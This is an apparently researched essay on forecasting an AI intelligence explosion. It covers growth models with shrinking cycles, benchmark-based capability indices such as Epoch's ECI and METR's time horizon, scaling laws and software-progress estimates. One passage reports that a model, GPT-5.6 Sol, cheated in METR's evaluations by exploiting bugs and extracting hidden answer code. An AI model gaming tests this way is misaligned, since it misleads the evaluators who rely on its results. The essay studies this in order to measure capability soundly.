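Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, cycle n takes 1/n years and multiplies an index of I by 2^I. In the second, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. Only the second has a singularity, but the first is the one to worry about. If both start at 1, the first has an index with 620 digits after about 25 months, while the second has gained roughly two points by then and takes about a century to reach infinity.

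The theorem also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which forecasters measure more often. In the recurrence with fixed one-year cycles, the doubling time falls from 1.7 years during the first cycle to about three months during the fifth. A doubling time that keeps falling towards zero means growth is faster than exponential, but whether there could be a singularity also depends on how long the cycles take.

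### Chip generations that keep getting shorter

Chips provide a simple example of cycles that shrink fast enough. Suppose computing speed doubles with each generation of chips, and AI does all the work of developing the next one. When the AI runs twice as fast, it needs half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

and the speed is infinite at year 4.

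Ord derives this example from a more detailed model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two smooth equations:

dc/dt = M × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and starts at 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and M is yearly spending on artificial computer scientists. In the first equation, the number of AI researchers grows as fast as the money can buy them. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to c. The constant 0.173 makes the price halve every four years while c stays at 1, which was roughly the trend in 1985. When c reaches 2, the price halves every two years.

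With any positive spending, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years if M = 1, meaning that a year's spending at constant prices would match the whole human community. It takes 11 years if M = 0.1 and 21 and a half if M = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only 17 years.

Solomonoff expected computing to be cheap enough by about 2025 for this process to begin on $10 million a year. That would put the singularity in about 2036, provided researchers had worked out the necessary software. He didn't expect growth to be literally infinite, but he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold. He was least sure of the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor.

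Moravec's results show that the speed doesn't even have to double each time. In Ord's version, the machines of generation n could be n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, the later ones take 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, and the total is about 3.3 years. (This is sooner than with doubling because the second generation is already four times as fast.) If the machines are only n times as fast, the total is infinite and there is no singularity. The boundary is again of the form n × log(n) × log(log(n)) × …

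These models make optimistic assumptions about research. Moravec himself noted that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. Hal Finney, in a message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. The continued growth of the chip industry's staff and budgets supports his view.

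The schedule also quickly becomes absurd. In the series that ends at year 4, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. People or machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time.

### How short a cycle can get

Ord's examples of improvement loops range in length from seconds, for an agent that rewrites its scaffold (the software tools around the model), to decades, for a new technology for printing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares three broader loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories.

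The quickest improvement loop, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold, also changes the least. The agent may improve for a while, but the model inside stays the same, so the gains probably run out soon. A large improvement is likely to need a new model, which takes longer.

Faster research shortens only part of each cycle. If a six-month cycle consists of four months of research followed by a two-month training run, AI that makes the research ten times faster would cut the cycle to 2.4 months. Even infinitely fast research would not bring the cycle below two months unless the AI also shortened the training run.

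AI might well be able to shorten the cycles. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each generation of AI makes the next one slightly quicker to train and run. If such improvements continued forever, the cycles could shrink fast enough for a singularity, but Eth and Davidson don't claim that they could continue forever. Ord expects every loop to have some minimum length, even if AI can make it much shorter than it is today. He doesn't estimate that minimum, but the table above shows that the third year looks very different with five-week cycles than with six-month cycles.

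### The phases of an explosion

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity. What replaces it depends on how much each cycle adds. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, a fixed gain per cycle produces a straight line and a fixed percentage gain produces exponential growth. Ord finds the second case quite plausible, and it leads him to four phases:

| Phase | Length of a cycle | Growth of the index |
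|---|---|---|
| Human speed | set by human researchers | exponential |
| Acceleration | falls as AI does more of the work | faster than exponential |
| Machine speed | close to its minimum | exponential, but much faster than at first |
| Plateau | close to its minimum | slows as capability approaches a ceiling |

Suppose each cycle raises the index by 20%. The first cycle takes a year, and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The index grows 20% in the first year. After 24 cycles, or 9.2 years, it has risen about 80-fold and the cycles have reached their minimum length. From then on, the index grows almost ninefold a year.

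Without the minimum, the same cycles would add up to exactly ten years, and the index would become infinite at year 10. With the minimum, it is about 410 at year 10 and 3,700 at year 11. A forecaster who fitted a power law to the first nine years would find p ≈ 1.6 and predict a singularity at year 10. The fit would be good and the explanation correct, but the prediction would fail within months of the last data point. The forecast would still have given useful warning of very fast growth.

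The plateau needs a separate cause, because shorter cycles don't limit the level of capability. Ord models it by subtracting a term that is small at first and grows with the index. The standard example is logistic growth:

dI/dt = k × I − k × I² / K

Here K is the ceiling. When the index is at 1% of K, it grows at 99% of its original percentage rate, so the ceiling has almost no effect. At half of K, the percentage rate has halved, and the rate falls to zero as the index approaches K. Growth could slow because the system is close to the best possible design. It could also slow because the system has become so large and complex that further changes are difficult, which could stop progress well short of the best design.

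The machine-speed phase depends heavily on each cycle adding a fixed percentage gain. If ideas get harder to find, each cycle might add 20%, then 15%, then 11%, and growth would slow as soon as the cycles stopped getting shorter. If better AI makes larger discoveries, as in the p = 2 recurrence, growth would stay faster than exponential even if cycle length were constant. The phases are therefore one plausible sequence, and the theorem doesn't imply that events will follow it.

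### What results about infinity mean for finite growth

Real capability will almost certainly stay finite, so the theorem sorts processes by behaviour that none of them is likely to show. Ord acknowledges this but points out that classifications based on infinity are often useful in finite settings, for example when computer scientists study how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. He hopes the same is true here but doesn't claim that it must be.

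One of his own cases shows how misleading the classification can be. If dI/dt = e^I, the index has a singularity, but it rises only as the negative logarithm of the time left. With time in years, the index is about 17 one second before it becomes infinite. If anything interrupted the process in that last second, the growth would look slow in retrospect. For planning over the next few years, the generation time and the gain per cycle are more useful to know than whether the equation has a singularity.

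Measurements can't settle the matter either. An exponent p above 1 today may not remain above 1, as in Burtsev's model. Ord treats such a measurement as only limited evidence for an explosion. He would also consider how p changes over time, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

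Growth slower than a singularity could still be dangerous. Suppose AI makes every step of research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The curve keeps its shape, with no singularity or further acceleration, but Ord notes that each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

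## Building a capability index from benchmarks

The examples so far assumed a value for I. In practice, researchers build it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an automatic score. Benchmarks don't usually stay useful for long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 reached 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Since 2024, the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and models can't legitimately score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

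Scores on a harder test don't continue the series from the old one. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from 2025, compares with 90% on MMLU. A test that is far too hard or far too easy also hides differences between models. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

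### One scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has an ability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

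score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

Researchers observe only the scores, so they use a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce those scores most closely. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

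A small example can be solved by hand. Take an easy and a hard benchmark, both with a slope of 1, and an old and a new model. A score of s means that ability exceeds difficulty by ln(s/(1−s)). If we set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0, the rest follows from three scores:

- The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0.
- The new model scores 88% on the easy benchmark. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, its ability is 2.
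- The new model scores 27% on the hard benchmark. Since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, the difficulty of that benchmark is 3.

The method also predicts a score that nobody has measured. The old model should get σ(0 − 3), or about 5%, on the hard benchmark.

Now suppose a third model comes out and its developer runs only the hard benchmark, on which it scores 73%. Its ability is therefore 4. The oldest and newest models have no test in common, but we can still compare them because the middle model took both tests. The full set of scores, measured and predicted, is:

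| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| New | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Newest | 4 | 98% | 73% |

Ability rises by 2 each time. Someone who looked only at the easy benchmark would see gains of 38 and then 10 percentage points and conclude that progress was running out. On the hard benchmark, the gains are 22 and then 46 points, which looks like rapid acceleration.

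Real benchmarks also differ in slope, so separating slope from difficulty takes more scores than this. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply, but over a narrower range.

The strength of the links between old and new models depends on how much their tests overlap. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes reveal little about ability. Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the newest benchmarks, since hardly any model does well on them yet. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

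### What the numbers on the index mean

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all and doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which puts GPT-4 at roughly 125.

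GPT-5 is thus 66% above GPT-4 on one scale and 20% above it on the other, but neither percentage is meaningful, just as 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. Comparisons between gaps are meaningful, however. On either scale, OpenAI's o1-mini lies about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The ECI's zero is arbitrary, and moving it changes the estimate of p, as the earlier example of adding one point to every score showed. A modeller using the recurrence therefore can't read p off a chart of the ECI.

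The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well, as the predictions explain about 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension of ability, called "Claudiness", on which models score high if they are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

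The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI warns that existing values can shift slightly whenever it adds new models or tests.

Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates it from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI values aren't comparable with public ECI values. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its AECI value especially uncertain. Anthropic worries most that another reasonable choice of benchmarks would have raised or lowered the result.

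For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the values of all the models on the chart changed slightly. Outsiders can't check the effect because most of the evaluations are private.

### How METR fits the time horizon

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same curve, but it takes the difficulty of each task from people instead of estimating it from AI scores. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. They timed skilled people on the tasks, let AI agents attempt them, and fitted a curve for each agent:

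success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β determines how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent's 50% time horizon, h, is four hours and β is 1. The agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With the same h and β = 0.5, it would be 15 minutes.

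The human times come from contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average and start with no background on the project. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

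Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for four hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

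The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Doubling all the human times, for example, doubles all the horizons without changing how fast they grow. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. It could arise if METR had given the harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

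### Why the time horizon reached its ceiling

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, but capable models now fail too few of the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The Decoder counts five tasks of 16 hours or more, and METR marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

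On a saturated multiple-choice test, scores bunch together near the top. METR's estimates instead become very uncertain, because the fitted curve extends past the last task and very little data constrains it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

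METR later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Several other defensible choices would also change it:

- Leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.
- Capping the length of every task at eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.
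- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowers the horizon to nine hours, even though this makes the model's record strictly better.

The shape of the curve explains the last result, which looks absurd. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve extends to longer tasks. If we remove those failures, the curve becomes steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to just over two hours.

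Cheating caused even more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In METR's tests, a model cheats when it exploits a bug or breaks the rules of the task, for example by extracting the hidden source code that contains the answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had evaluated in the same setup, and its result depended almost entirely on how to count it:

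| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest differ by more than four doublings, which is over a year of progress at recent rates. A modeller who put this index into the recurrence could therefore get very different results for the latest step depending on which value they chose.

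Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive to time. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 in wages, and few experienced programmers would give up a month to do it. METR has nevertheless extended its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and more of them are open-ended. METR had to estimate how long the new tasks would take, so their positions on the scale are less certain.

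### The same progress on different scales

Even perfect data would not determine which scale to use. If we replace every value of an index with its logarithm, its square or any other increasing function, the models stay in the same order, but the shape of the index's curve over time can change completely.

For example, suppose a chess program gains 400 Elo points with every new version. The table shows four ways to measure the program, ignoring draws. The last two use an opponent with a fixed rating of 2,800.

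| Version | Elo rating | Strength | Chance of winning | Games per defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 10 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 91% | 11 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 10,000 | 99% | 101 |

Steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in strength. Against a fixed opponent, the chance of winning follows an S-curve, which would suggest that progress speeds up and then stops, while the number of games per defeat barely changes at first and then rises rapidly. If new versions come out once a year, p is 0 when I is the Elo rating and 1 when I is strength, even though the program is the same.

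AI researchers face this choice with their two favourite indices. Ho and colleagues compared abilities with time horizons and found that

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

fits quite well, explaining 85% of the variation. Each additional 0.19 units of ability doubles the time horizon. On the published scale, that was about five ECI points when Epoch AI launched the index. The ECI can thus rise along a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, and both would describe the same models.

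Neither scale is obviously the natural one. Equal steps in the ECI mean equal changes in the log-odds of a correct answer, which is convenient for statistics but needn't correspond to equal amounts of research ability. The time horizon has familiar units, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that they are uneven. It estimates from the data how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, and finds that difficulty hardly increases between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. While models are in the two-to-30-minute range, their horizon will rise quickly without much improvement in underlying capability.

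Changing the definition of success can also change the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR has given little weight to its data on human reliability because the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

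### What survives a change of scale

Ord found that these choices don't affect whether an index has a finite-time singularity, or when. If an index has one, its logarithm has one on the same date, because when a quantity grows without bound, its logarithm does too, though more slowly.

The earlier example with p = 2 reaches infinity at year 2. Its values at four dates show how differently the two scales behave on the way there:

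| Year | Index | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 1.99 | 200 | 5.3 |
| 1.9999 | 20,000 | 9.9 |

The logarithm stays small for most of the two years, but it exceeds every finite level before year 2. A quantity is also finite whenever its logarithm is, so a modeller can't remove a singularity by taking logarithms or create one by undoing them.

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure capability. The double-exponential process from the section on separate cycles starts at 2 and reaches 6.6, 168 and 1.1 million over the next three years. The natural logarithms of these values are 0.7, 1.9, 5.1 and 13.9, which grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line. A claim that AI capability is growing faster than exponentially therefore needs to specify the scale. So does a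 claim that growth is faster than it was a year ago, because an uneven scale such as Fithian's could by itself make growth appear to speed up.

Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Elo is similar to strength, but not to the chance of beating a fixed opponent, which can't exceed 100%. His result applies only to similar measures and, like his theorem on cycles, concerns only behaviour at infinity.

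### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

When two measures aren't similar, one can go to infinity while the other changes only slightly. In Ord's earlier example, the average time between failures becomes infinite when a system's accuracy rises from 99.9% to 100%, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point.

The horizon that compares models with people can reach infinity even sooner. It is the task length at which a model's success rate drops below the human rate. If a model beats people on short tasks and its success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, the two curves never cross and the horizon is infinite, even if the model fails at most long tasks.

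Computational measures have the same problem, though less obviously. Ord points out that unlimited effective compute would solve many problems but might not help on tasks where answer quality can't be checked automatically, because much recent progress has relied on training with automatic checks. Effective compute could therefore grow without limit while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

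He also doubts that measures such as the time between failures would themselves drive an explosion, because an infinite value doesn't make the next model arrive any sooner.

### What the indices leave out

Both indices depend on automatic scoring, which favours tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. Much research isn't like that, because it includes choosing a promising question. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Its November update includes some work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

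*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks seriously overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice. It relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where research tasks were messier and AI could only manage much shorter ones. The data are valuable because they come from real work, but they include almost nothing from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable figures. The essay reports that the gap between tests and real work is widening, which would distort the trend used in the recurrence. A constant gap wouldn't matter much, since it would only rescale the index.

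Ho and colleagues also omit price and speed from their model, and benchmark scores often depend on how much inference compute the tester allows. This omission is serious for feedback because if two AI models have the same ECI but one needs a tenth of the compute per task, the same chips can run ten times as many copies of the more efficient model.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others, so the public index may understate how far those models are behind. Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report all scores, including unflattering ones. These measures don't correct for models that really have improved on the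 tests but have improved less elsewhere.

Finally, the public indices cover only models that outsiders can test, whereas a company can use its newest model for research months before release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which had access to three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were not public when METR reported in November. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including such models raised one estimate of Anthropic's recent rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

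### What the recurrence needs from I

The recurrence I_{t+1} = f(I_t, compute) requires that two developers with the same I and the same compute get the same next value. If they don't, the modeller has left out a variable that affects growth. Current indices fail this test in the case just described, where two equally able AI models differ tenfold in running cost. The modeller can add efficiency as a separate variable, as many growth models in this literature do, or define I as the research that a unit of compute can produce.

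The index must also measure the abilities that speed up AI research. A model that improves only at geography would raise a general index without speeding up research, while a model that specialises in research engineering might speed up research without raising the index. These abilities must be measured in the best system the company uses internally, including the tools around it. The AECI comes closest to measuring that system because Anthropic can include its own unreleased models, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

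The capability index, I, should not be calculated from compute or the date, because the recurrence would then only reproduce the assumption built into the index. The ECI meets this requirement because it uses only benchmark scores. The tests must also be hard enough that the best models still fail many of them. Otherwise, an apparent change in growth may result from a lack of harder tests, as it could have with Opus 4.6.

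To estimate p, a modeller needs a capability scale whose zero and unit mean something for research. The time horizon meets this requirement and the ECI doesn't, but an hour of human work isn't a constant amount of difficulty for an AI. A modeller could instead measure a system by how many times faster it makes a fixed research team, where 1 means no help, or measure it in effective compute.

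## How much capability a given amount of compute buys

With a capability index, a modeller can ask what extra compute does at a single date, when software stays the same.

### Scaling laws

Researchers know most about how training compute affects prediction error. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, starts from the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

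loss = L₀ + u / N^x + v / D^y

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, since text is never fully predictable. Researchers find the other constants by training many models of different sizes.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that data should grow more slowly than the model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. (They called their own model Chinchilla, and the rule is now known as Chinchilla scaling.)

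If the developer divides the compute well, the part of the loss above L₀ falls as a power of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from its own small experiments. It also cites 0.154 from Hoffmann's team, who used different data and split text into tokens differently. With these exponents, ten times the compute removes between 19% and 30% of the loss above L₀. Halving that loss would take about 1,700 times the compute with the smaller exponent and about 90 times with the larger one.

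### From loss to index points

A lower loss usually means a more capable model, but the formula doesn't predict benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues therefore relate their ability scale, which underlies the ECI, directly to compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + q

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and q is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models that differ in training compute but share the same methods and data. Three families of Meta's open Llama models, with four models each, met this condition. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises ability by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units.

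Ten times as much compute adds about nine ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and score 130 and 150 on the published index, so one unit equals about 24 points. Across the three families, the gain from ten times the compute ranges from 7 to 11 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, nine points is about eight months of progress at the frontier. Since effective compute is the product of compute and software efficiency, software that is ten times as efficient should also add nine points.

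The effect of more compute on a benchmark score depends on how steep the benchmark's curve is. On WinoGrande, the easy test that fixes the scale, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 60%. On a benchmark with a curve five times as steep, it would raise the score from 50% to 87%.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that the time horizon rises with training compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Combining Ho and colleagues' value of k with their conversion from ability to time horizon makes it 4.2 times as long for the same increase in compute. Both estimates come from open models, and nobody outside the companies that build closed models can check whether those models respond to compute in the same way.

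### How fast software improves

In its essay on software progress, Epoch AI describes two ways researchers estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. One is to find the AI models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to their compute over time. The other is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and date to all the AI models at once.

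In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) mainly used a statistical model, which added the year to the loss formula and was fitted to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two text-prediction tests. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to better models than growth in software efficiency.

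For the ability scale, the calculation is short. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k shows how much extra compute would have had the same effect: e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. The result is very sensitive to k, as the three Llama families show:

| Model family | k | ECI points from ten times the compute | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
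| LLaMA | 0.18 | 10 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 | 20-fold |

If compute seems to help less, more of the observed progress has to come from software. Ho and colleagues don't know why k is so low for LLaMA 3.1 and trust that family less, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits lines to the scores of models from 2023 to 2025. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmark index. The estimated rate of catch-up algorithmic progress differs by capability level, with a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold.

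| Estimate | Measure of capability | Software progress per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis index | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The range in the top row comes from a later calculation with updated data. The original range was only about 2 to 5. MIRI's range is from its forecast for the following year, which has a central value of 20-fold.

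MIRI's figure is much higher partly because it measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Developers can reduce that compute by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an older model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. But distillation needs a better model to copy, so it doesn't show how to advance the frontier with the same compute. A modeller who used 60-fold a year in the recurrence for the frontier would greatly overestimate its growth.

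Fitting lines to a few models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, software efficiency would rise 244-million-fold a year. But MIRI's result doesn't seem to depend on a few such cases. One reply in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists three capability levels that don't include the disputed models, and they still give rates of 16- to 26-fold a year.

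Estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Two measure the efficiency of training and the third measures the efficiency of running models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's essay estimates software progress at about tenfold a year when training after the initial stage is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Its author, who also led the 2024 study, says his guess could change from day to day.

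### Whether compute and software can be separated

The statistical estimates assume that all developers have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill argues that this can bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their software is.

If companies with better software use less data because they can win without it, the records will show AI models with little data doing almost as well as those with a lot. Fitting a statistical model to these records then understates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement over the years to software. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, the estimate of software progress is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when the correlation between software quality and data was −0.5, and at 16.5%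 when it was +0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study exaggerates the growth rate. It found an exponent on data in the loss formula of only about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that keep the software fixed. Taken at face value, this gap means the study's logarithmic growth rate is nine times too high, and correcting for it would reduce a tripling each year to growth of only 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the experiments and the study also differ in other ways. A rate that low would be hard to reconcile with a direct comparison by Epoch AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on MMLU, which implies software progress of two- to fivefold a year.

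Part of that gain may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest design cut it by 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7 ≈ 44) would therefore overestimate the total about threefold.

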